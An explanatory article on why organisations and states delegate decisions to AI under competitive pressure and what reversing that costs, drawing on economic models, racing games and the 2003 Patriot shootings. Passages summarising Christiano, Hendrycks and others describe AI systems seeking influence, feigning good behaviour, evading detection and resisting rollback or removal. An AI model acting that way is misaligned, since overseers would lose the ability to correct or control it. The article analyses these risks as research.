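# Competitive Pressure to Delegate Decisions to AI, and Whether Delegation Can Be Reversed

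## What it means to delegate a decision to AI and to take it back

An organisation delegates a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) when it lets an AI system make the decision, or lets the system influence it so strongly that the person in charge rarely overrules the system. Armies, trading firms and other companies do this to save money or get better results, but also under competitive pressure, because they expect to lose out if their rivals delegate and they don't. Some would prefer to keep people in charge if everyone else did the same. Whether they can reverse the delegation depends on what they handed over and what they would count as taking it back.

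Suppose a bank receives an application for a €20,000 loan. At first, a loan officer reads the file, sees a computer model's risk score, and decides. Later, the model drafts the decision, and the bank sends it only if the officer approves. When applications pile up, the bank lets the model's decision take effect after an hour unless an officer stops it. Finally, the bank removes the one-hour wait. The model approves the loan and releases the money, and officers see only monthly totals.

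The switch from the approval rule to the veto rule changed what happens when an officer does nothing. Her inaction used to hold up the loan, and now the loan goes out unless she stops it. The model need not have improved for this to happen.

Engineers describe such steps as levels of automation. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the best-known scale in 2000, with ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives a person limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. From level 7 upward it acts first and tells people less and less about it, until at level 10 it ignores them. A report on aviation by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes five broader modes, which fit the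 loan more easily. The last column of the table lists terms common in military and policy debates. A human *in the loop* must approve each action, a human *on the loop* can watch and veto, and a human *out of the loop* has no part in individual actions.

| Mode (MITRE) | Who decides and acts | The loan | Position of the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | The person | The officer reads the file and decides | No machine involved |
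| Decision support | The person, after a suggestion | The officer decides with a score in view | In the loop |
| Consensual AI | The system, if the person agrees | The model's decision goes out on approval | In the loop |
| Monitored AI | The system, unless the person vetoes | The decision takes effect after an hour | On the loop |
| Fully automated | The system | The model decides and pays out | Out of the loop |

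A single level of automation rarely describes a whole organisation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied their scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bank may fully automate the credit check and still have an officer decide whether to approve the loan. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, treats authority as specific to each action, so permissions to recommend, execute, stop and reassign work are granted separately. The bank's model might be allowed to approve loans but not to change the lending rules. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of AI agents in supply chains, distinguishes authority, which is what a system may decide, from autonomy, which is how independently it works. A model with authority over only small loans may still handle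 all of them without involving a person.

### Formal and real authority

The levels describe procedure and do not settle who controls the result, because an officer who must approve every loan may still approve whatever the model recommends. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard account of the difference between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over decisions. The paper concerns human organisations, such as a company whose shareholders nominally control a board that approves its executives' plans with little scrutiny.

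Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who proposes projects. Let the loan officer be the principal and the AI system the agent. The principal learns which project is best with probability *E*, and the agent learns it with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, she accepts its proposal, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as their interests coincide. Her expected payoff is

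*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself. The agent has real authority whenever it is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose the officer has time to understand one file in ten, and the system has a usable recommendation for 95 files in a hundred. Then the system settles 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the applications, and her signature is on all of them.

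In the model, an officer who hasn't informed herself does best to accept the proposal, because some projects are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse, so rubber-stamping shouldn't be put down to laziness. She also gains less from informing herself as the system gets better. Each extra unit of *E* is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her, which is 0.70*B* with a mediocre system (α = 0.6, *e* = 0.5) and about 0.15*B* with a good one (α = 0.9, *e* = 0.95), a drop of almost four-fifths. Real authority can therefore pass to a machine because the machine is good, without anyone deciding to hand it over. Overload and urgency have the same effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with many subordinates learns less about each one's work, and that she investigates less thoroughly the sooner a decision loses its value.

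The 1997 model needs two qualifications when the agent is a machine. First, its result that an uninformed principal loses all control assumes that even a proposal she would not have chosen is no worse for her than doing nothing. If the agent might propose something harmful, she can use her formal authority to keep some control, by refusing to sign until the agent supplies evidence she can verify. The bank, for example, would refuse any loan for which the system cannot produce checkable proof of income. Second, much of the model deals with encouraging a human subordinate to show initiative, which software does not need but the officer does. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal who chooses whether a person or an AI system should have the decision. It finds that a principal who wants the person to keep learning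 about the options is more likely to leave the decision with that person, even though the AI system's choices would be closer to her own wishes.

A system can also gain real authority before anyone signs off on a decision. Imagine the bank receives 500 applications and the model passes 40 to the officer, who studies them all carefully and picks 20. She has made a real choice among the 40, but the model rejected the other 460 before she was involved. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, written at the Bank for International Settlements, argues more generally that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off.

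Park describes a complication that Aghion and Tirole did not have to face, which he calls stacked delegation. A company that buys an AI model from a vendor can change its own instructions to the model, but not the values and limits that the vendor trained in. To test whether such limits matter, Park gave commercial models 20 business scenarios with two options each. He also tested one openly available model before and after its vendor's alignment training, the stage that fits a model to chosen values. After this training, the open model was much less able to switch its recommendation when circumstances gave a legitimate reason to, and leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Because the scenarios were constructed, the results show that the constraint exists, but not how often it changes decisions at real firms.

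An outsider could judge who holds real authority at the bank by counting how often the superior overrules the subordinate, as Aghion and Tirole suggest, though they warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to fail. The same problem arises with a model trained on officers' past decisions. An override rate of 1% could mean that the officers no longer check its recommendations, or that the model has learned to predict their decisions. The bank could find out which by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and seeing whether anyone objects. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, approval offers little protection unless the reviewer has adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Where these are missing, the bank has only nominal oversight, meaning approval that exists on paper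 but cannot change the outcome.

### What reversal can mean

People who say that a firm could always reverse its use of AI may mean any of three things. *Undoing an outcome* changes the result of one decision, as when the bank grants a loan that it wrongly refused. *Replacing the system* changes which machine decides. *Taking the decision back* returns real authority over a whole kind of decision to people, which takes more than a new rule that officers must sign off again. If the officer still understands only one file in ten, that rule puts her back in the loop but doesn't change the 86%.

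Any one of these can be possible while the others are not. Suppose the bank dismissed its loan officers five years ago. It can still correct a wrong refusal when a customer complains, and it can switch to another supplier's model over a weekend, but it has nobody who could judge 10,000 applications a month. It lacks fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills, tools and procedures for doing the work without the AI system. Suppose instead that the bank kept its officers, but its software works with only one supplier's model. It can take lending decisions back tomorrow, but it cannot switch to another model. It also cannot get an applicant the house she lost because the refusal came on the day of the sale, or recover the money it lent to a fraudster who has left the country.

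*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* gives the common advice that organisations may delegate routine and reversible actions broadly but should demand stronger authorisation for those that are costly or hard to reverse. This is sensible for single outcomes, but it does not ensure that an organisation can later take back the work it delegates. A bank could delegate only small loans that are easy to correct and still find after some years that it cannot take lending back, because its junior officers used to learn the job by handling small loans.

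In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent may start a project without prior approval, and the principal may stop it afterwards at a cost *c*. If stopping a loan costs the bank €400, it will step in to prevent a loss of €5,000 but not one of €100. The bank has a real right to overrule, but in most cases the cost keeps it from using that right. Their examples range from halting a single project to impeaching a president, so *c* covers both the cost of undoing an outcome and the cost of regaining authority. For AI, it helps to separate the two. The cost of return, written *k*, is everything an actor must spend or lose to take a decision back, and it can be very large even when any single error is easy to correct.

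Part of *k* depends on what rivals do. Suppose the bank would spend €2 million on hiring and training new officers, and lose another €5 million in business because its officers need three days to answer applicants while its competitors answer in three minutes. Returning alone would then cost €7 million. If every bank returned together, applicants would have nowhere faster to go, so most of the €5 million loss would disappear and the bank would pay about €2 million. A return that would ruin one firm acting alone may therefore be affordable if all firms return together, but someone has to coordinate them. The reverse can also happen. If only 50 experienced loan officers remain in the country, one small bank can hire them and go back to human judgement, but the whole industry cannot.

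### Where the worry comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised the problem of correcting machines in time well before there was much AI. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which grew out of a lecture in December 1959, attacked the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. Wiener pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. He granted that people might well understand such a machine eventually, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task.

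Wiener argued that an operator who can switch a machine off must also know when to do so. He compared an operator without this knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. His commercial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles he cannot sell before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that where a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The argument applies even to a single operator with one machine and does not depend on competition.

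*What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the online forum LessWrong by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how things would go wrong if people failed to make AI systems that try to do what their users intend. Christiano thought this account more likely than a sudden attack by one powerful machine. In the first half, institutions hand more and more to systems that pursue measurable targets such as profit or reported crime, and the targets slowly diverge from what people wanted. Some states try to slow this down, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily" because their rivals do not. In the second half, some systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well while that helps them gain it, until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. Leaders may then find that their authority is only nominal, for example when automated forces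 ignore a commander's order. Later writers took up the slower part of this account under the name gradual disempowerment.

*What failure looks like* describes a scenario and doesn't estimate how likely it is. In the comments, Christiano wrote that his median expectation at the time was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, also commented and doubted that the slow decline could last. He argued that if people had AI systems that were fairly well aligned with human wishes, they would use them to build better ones and would collectively reverse most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to reverse it, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Shulman's optimistic case therefore depends on everyone reversing course together, and the difficulties a single state would face in slowing down alone don't rule that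 out.

In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano gave reasons to doubt that such a joint return would remain possible. He imagined a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers, and said that over time "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes". He said that the system as a whole would be strong enough to stop the attempt, and that almost no one doing anything in the world by then, counting the AI workers, would want it to succeed.

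## Why rivals delegate when both would prefer not to

In a hypothetical example, two neighbouring states, A and B, must each choose whether officers or an AI system will decide when to fire their air defences. The AI system reacts faster, so a state that delegates alone gains a military edge worth *g*, and its neighbour loses the same amount. Some of the system's mistakes harm the state that owns it, by an amount *c*. Others harm the neighbour, by an amount *e*, for example when the system shoots down one of the neighbour's airliners. The example uses the made-up values *g* = 3, *c* = 1 and *e* = 3.

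If only A delegates, A gets 3 − 1 = 2. B loses 3 from A's edge and 3 from A's mistakes, so it gets −3 − 3 = −6. If both delegate, the two edges cancel, and each state suffers from its own mistakes and its neighbour's, so each gets −1 − 3 = −4. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps control** | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| **A delegates** | 2, −6 | −4, −4 |

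If B keeps control, A gets 2 by delegating and 0 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets −4 by delegating and −6 by holding back. Delegating therefore leaves A better off by 2, or *g* − *c*, in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both delegate whenever *g* exceeds *c*, and here both end up 4 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The external cost *e* does not affect the decision, because A suffers from B's mistakes whatever A does, so both states would still delegate if *e* were 300 instead of 3.

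Delegation often saves money, which makes *c* negative. If it saved each state 1, both would still end up at −2 and regret delegating. If it saved each state 4, both would end up at 1 and have no reason to regret it. Much ordinary automation is probably like the second case and can be explained without a theory of competitive pressure.

Suppose both states have delegated and want to go back, and that going back lowers a state's payoff by *k*. A state that goes back alone gets −6 − *k*, compared with −4 if it keeps delegating, so neither would go back alone even if *k* were zero. If they go back together, each gets −*k*, which is better than −4 only when *k* is below 4. At *k* = 5, both do better to keep delegating, although both would have been better off if neither had started. Because *k* tends to rise as trained people leave, it could pass 4 while the two states are still negotiating.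 Even a successful joint return brings them back to the top left of the table, where each can again gain 2 by delegating alone.

### When the game is a different one

The result needs *g* to exceed *c*. If the faster system brought no edge, a state would lose 1 by delegating, whatever its neighbour did, and neither would delegate. Some formal treatments assume the edge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down to work on safety then becomes less secure by definition, and all states cut safety to the minimum. But that measure of security leaves out safety, so the conclusion depends more on the choice of measure than on how states behave.

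The edge may also matter mainly to the side that lacks it. A state with no plans to attack gains little from having faster defences than a slow neighbour, but it could be helpless against a fast one. If the edge adds only 0.5 to the payoff of the state that has it but still subtracts 3 from the other's, delegating alone yields 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is worse than 0. Delegating when the neighbour delegates still yields −4, compared with −6 for not delegating. Each state therefore delegates only if it expects the other to, which game theorists call an assurance game. The game has two stable outcomes, in which either both states keep people in charge or both delegate to machines. Keeping people in charge takes a good deal of trust, because with these numbers a state does better to delegate once it thinks the chance of its neighbour delegating is above one in five.

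It matters which of the two games rivals are in, because in an assurance game a joint return from delegation holds without enforcement once each side believes the other has gone back. Writers on AI often confuse the two. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) models the choice between checking AI output and passing it on unchecked as a prisoner's dilemma. But the "delegation lock-in" that Hila predicts occurs when careful users stop checking because most others already have and they would otherwise fall behind. That is closer to an assurance game, in which a careful majority could have kept its members careful. The paper is theoretical and has no data on which description fits real offices.

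Both games appear in the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. If the states think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the value of winning, they race. If they think it would be large enough, each pauses out of self-interest, without any agreement. Between these extremes, the outcome sometimes depends on trust, and sometimes the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two are almost level. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is still limited but growing, as more people come to fear a loss of control.

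### Racing models

In the air defence example, most of the damage from a state's mistakes falls on its neighbour. In racing models, rivals also take risks that could ruin themselves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started this literature with a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's does, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

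When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution takes three steps. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times the enmity. Against this, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster, but this costs it something only if it would have won anyway, which happens once in *n* times with *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

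safety level = μ / (enmity × *n*),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. For two bitter enemies with μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and disaster is as likely as not. With five of them it falls to 0.2, so disaster has a probability of 80%. If the two enemies become half as hostile, they take no risks at all.

The number of teams matters because each suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with many rivals it seldom expects to. A more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives a similar result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it as showing that splitting an industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed. These models are about building AI, but the safety level could equally represent how much human review a firm keeps when it uses AI.

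Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds if the two bitter enemies know their own capabilities, or each other's. A team has a reason to cut corners if it sees a rival close behind or knows that it is weak.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research moves forward at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they keep pace with safety. In between, either can happen. Secrecy is harmful in this model because restraint is harder to keep up when a firm can hide its progress for a while.

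The two findings are compatible, because the teams in the older model choose only once and can't respond to what a rival does. If A and B instead play the air defence game every year, and each would respond to the other's delegation by delegating permanently, A weighs a gain of 2 this year against a loss of 4 in every later year. It holds back if it values next year at least a third as much as this one. If B needs an extra year to notice, A gains 2 in both years, and it holds back only if it values next year at least 58% as much as this one. The second case is more realistic, because delegation is often hard to see from outside when an officer may still sign every order.

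In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research favours restraint but doesn't guarantee it. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance, it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race at some levels of risk.

### Selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that delegation would spread even if rivals made no strategic calculation, because companies and countries that resist it would lose ground to those that don't. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, expects oversight to disappear gradually. People check an AI system's output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the organisation drops the checks to save money. It then gives the system vaguer tasks, such as planning a whole marketing campaign, along with the bank accounts and staff to carry them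 out.

The same argument applies to the AI systems themselves. Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three of these requirements, which biologists call the Lewontin conditions. Hendrycks infers that agents under weaker constraints will tend to spread because they have more options. An agent ordered not to get caught breaking the law, for example, can do everything a law-abiding agent can do, and more. Selection also makes delegation harder to reverse, because companies are more likely to switch off agents that are easy to remove. The agents that remain are those with a high *k*, even if nobody designed them that way.

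AI agents meet the Lewontin conditions, but Hendrycks points out that web browsers and political ideas do too. The conditions establish that there will be some selection, but not how strong it will be or which traits will win. A company whose agents break the law may lose customers and court cases, and selection then works against those agents. Much of the case for the bad outcome depends on a story that Hendrycks calls hypothetical, and he accepts that enough coordination could stop the process.

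Selection among firms can also be very slow. If firms that delegate start with 10% of a market and grow by 5% a year while the others grow by 2%, they need about 76 years to reach half of it. If the delegating firms grow by 20% a year instead, they need less than 14. So where the advantage is modest, most delegation will come from managers who copy their rivals long before the market forces them to. Copying is much faster, but the managers are still making a choice and might choose differently.

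### Delegation as commitment

A constraint can be an advantage in dealings with other people because it changes what they do, though Hendrycks treats it as a handicap. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain in bargaining by visibly giving up its freedom to back down, for instance by sending an agent who has no authority to make concessions. This gives rivals a reason to delegate that is unrelated to speed or cost. It also gives them a reason to make delegation hard to reverse, and so to want a high *k*, since a commitment they can easily cancel won't influence anyone.

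Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd worked out the competitive version in 1987, for company owners who delegate to managers. In a simple case, two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns 16 when both aim for profit. If one owner rewards her manager partly for sales, the manager produces more, the rival anticipates this and produces less, and her firm earns 18 while the rival earns 9. If both owners do it, each firm earns about 11.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma even though no manager makes a mistake and delegation itself costs nothing. Customers gain, though, because prices fall. If the firms compete by setting prices instead, each owner wants a less aggressive manager, and delegation raises both firms' profits.

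Commitment can also bring about cooperation, provided others can see it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake but want to cooperate only if the other person will. People cannot see each other's type, but they can see which AI the other person uses, and one kind of AI cannot defect.

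Without this constrained AI, nobody cooperates unless conditional cooperators make up at least half the population, but with it, cooperation appears once they make up more than a sixth. If they make up a third, 60% of them adopt the constrained AI, and the others cooperate when they meet it.

Selfish people exploit the constrained AI, however. At that same one-third share, they earn 1.8 on average, while conditional cooperators earn about 1.2. Ao and Wu assume that types who earn more become more common over time, so the conditional cooperators fall to a sixth and the constrained AI loses all its users. Hendrycks predicts a similar end point, but here the constraint fails because it worked well enough for selfish people to gain by exploiting it.

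The decline depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they may refuse, there is an equilibrium in which everybody, including selfish people, adopts the constrained AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Both types then earn 3 and the decline stops. It continues in other equilibria, so a right to refuse makes the good outcome possible but not certain. Firms have this right more often than states do, because a company can refuse to trade with another company's AI agent but a state can't choose its neighbours.

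Experiments with real people also show some benefit from delegation. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review studies in which a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when their members chose a ready-made software agent or programmed one than when they played for themselves. An agent follows its plan even when a person might react in anger to what others did in the last round. In one evolutionary model from the review, where delegation competes with personal play and people are assumed to make errors at different points in each, choosing a ready-made agent does best in the long run.

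But the gains in these experiments were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. Unlike in the air defence example, everyone in the group wants to reach the same target, and nobody profits from another member's failure. The games are therefore good evidence that delegation can help people keep a promise, but we can infer little from them about what rivals will do when *g* is large.

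Other studies in the review found that delegation makes people less honest and that people readily exploit AI agents they expect to be cooperative. Ao and Wu describe experiments by Köbis and colleagues that suggest why dishonesty rises. People asked for more dishonesty when they could give the machine a general goal than when they had to specify each action. Machines also carried out fully unethical instructions more readily than human agents did.

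### Where the pressure weakens

In the air defence game, the simplest way to remove the pressure is to make delegators bear more of the harm their mistakes cause. If a fraction *f* of the external harm falls on the delegator instead of its neighbour, delegating benefits the delegator only while 3 > 1 + 3*f*, or *f* < 2/3. Liability law could do this among companies, though hardly among states.

A laboratory game designed by Domingos and Han can be used to test how the size of this private risk matters. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules. Two companies develop AI for an average of nine rounds, without knowing the exact number in advance. In each round, each company chooses safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development is faster and pays more in every round, whatever the other company does. The company that gets further wins a prize of 100,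 or they split it if they tie. But a winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of this rises with its share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table gives a company's expected earnings if both companies make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
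| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At 10%, unsafe development is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe companies earn slightly more than two safe ones, so they would not want to stop. At 60%, the game is an assurance game, in which a company does best by matching its rival. An evolutionary model of the same game is consistent with these results. Its most common strategy is to always be unsafe at 10%, to start unsafe and then copy the rival at 60%, and to start safe and then copy the rival at 90%.

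Among human players, Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% conditions. Later unsafe choices were associated with the rival's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. Pham and colleagues then had language models play the game and found no common strategy among them. Rewording the game without changing its rules could change a model's later moves, which is a reason for caution about delegating the decision to race.

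External costs can also fall on the firms that cause them, if there are few enough firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce what those workers spend on the firms' products. With *N* equal firms, each loses only 1/*N* of the sales that its layoffs destroy. In the paper's illustrative case, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, and each layoff removes spending worth 35% of the wage. Firms in a very crowded market then automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits, while a monopolist automates the amount that maximizes its own. If AI saved only 10% of the wage, up to three firms would not automate at all, but four would begin to. The model concerns tasks more than decisions, and the 35% assumes that displaced workers recover just 30% of their lost income. If they soon found equally good jobs, firms would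 not automate too much.

Pressure also weakens when moving faster or taking less care gives little advantage. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take full precautions once capability matters enough (when μ is at least the enmity times the number of teams), because cutting corners then hardly improves their chances. There is disagreement about how large an advantage advanced AI would give. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the fear that it could let a state find its enemy's nuclear submarines and so disarm that enemy. The paper also reports political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence, and others' view that spies would soon wipe out any lead. If the sceptics are right, *g* is small. For the pressure to weaken, however, the governments concerned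 would also have to believe them, since a state that wrongly fears a first strike may still act on that fear.

A mistaken belief about B can decide whether A delegates in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where A delegates whatever it believes. Rendall and colleagues argue that a story about a race between the United States and China has taken hold in America, where a commission advising Congress called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. In their judgement, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Those who disagree can cite a plan for superintelligence, mentioned by Roussel and colleagues, that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced with more than $53 billion of investment, though one company's plan doesn't settle what the Chinese government wants. But with the numbers used earlier,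 a one-in-five suspicion is enough to make A delegate. B, which would have kept its officers in charge, then does better to delegate too, and A will take this as proof that it was right.

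## How speed shifts military decisions to machines

The faster system gave its owner an edge in the air defence example, but on a warship it may be the only system that works. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second comes over the ship's radar horizon about 25 kilometres away, so the crew has some 80 seconds to detect, identify and shoot it down. If the missile flies three times as fast, they have less than half a minute. Many ships carry a radar-guided gun, Phalanx, as their last defence. It fires when the missile is within a kilometre or two, and even the slower missile covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds.

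Short warning is only one way speed moves decisions to machines. A staff may have more targets than it can review, an enemy may jam the link between a weapon and its operator, or commanders may fear that a faster enemy will act first. Only that fear depends on what the enemy has delegated, so the other conditions can push an army towards automation even if its enemy uses no AI.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, points out that Phalanx, the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the US Army's Patriot air defence system can all choose and attack targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Armed forces have used such systems for decades. A commander decides when to switch on the automatic mode, and the crew can stop it, which puts them on the loop. With five seconds left, though, the crew's veto is nominal, and the decision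 that matters is the commander's earlier one to switch the mode on. The commander can switch it off in a moment, but the crew would then be too slow to stop a salvo of missiles. The cost of return, *k*, is almost entirely the harm that would follow if an attack came while the mode was off.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three airmen, and another American fighter bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it. These figures come from a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, cited in Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

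Officers held the formal authority to fire in both shootings. In the first, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the classification. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, recounts the second in his book *Army of None*. After the Tornado was lost, the batteries kept their launchers on standby. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. The software was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the software had fired at an American F/A-18.

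According to MIT Technology Review, the board found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A one-in-20,000 chance of a fatal mistake on each sortie would produce about two shootdowns on average. The equipment for telling friend from foe also performed very poorly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

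SpaceNews reported that the board wanted crews to play a greater part in choosing targets. This required a new rule and changes to software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, explained why in *Patriot Wars* (2017), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security. He argued that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever role the manual gives the crew. The Army could return formal authority from the software to crews in weeks, but it needed much longer to train them to use it.

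However, *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military software accidents to the way armed forces buy software, which may matter more than speed. If operators can comment only during final testing, it is too late to change the design, and they end up with confusing displays and hidden faults. Patriot's history gives this view some support. The Pentagon first designed the system against aircraft, then spent $3 billion after the 1991 Gulf War to improve how it tracks and destroys ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). If procurement is the cause, handing decisions back to the crew will achieve little while their displays are still misleading.

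### When the link fails

The operator of a small attack drone usually steers it by video over a radio link, and in Ukraine both sides jam these links heavily. Even without jamming, the signal often fails in the last few hundred metres, as the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Manufacturers have responded with software that locks on to a target the operator has picked and finishes the attack without the operator, who can then no longer call it off if a civilian approaches the target.

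Both sides also use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but it keeps the operator in control until impact. So although jamming gives armies a reason to delegate, an army that wants to keep people in charge can sometimes buy a jam-resistant link instead of a more autonomous weapon.

### "Speed wins" as policy

The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, bases policy on the fear of a faster enemy. Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed it on 9 January, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system pursues the goals people intend for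 it.

In the terms of the air defence game, Hegseth asserted that *g* exceeds *c*. He left out *e*, the harm to others, as the game predicts. He gave no estimate of either risk.

The orders that follow put pressure on each part of the department. Hegseth wanted vendors' latest models in service within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Managers of the leading projects must report monthly on how fast they deploy AI and how long their operations take. One of these projects develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Future funding will depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. A cautious officer who uses AI sparingly may therefore lose funding to one who uses it freely, even if no foreign rival gains anything. The strategy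 names no measure of how often people reject a system's recommendation.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to faster use, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. He also ordered modular designs so that the military can swap components quickly. Modular designs should make a system easier to replace, but they don't preserve the staff who could do the work without one.

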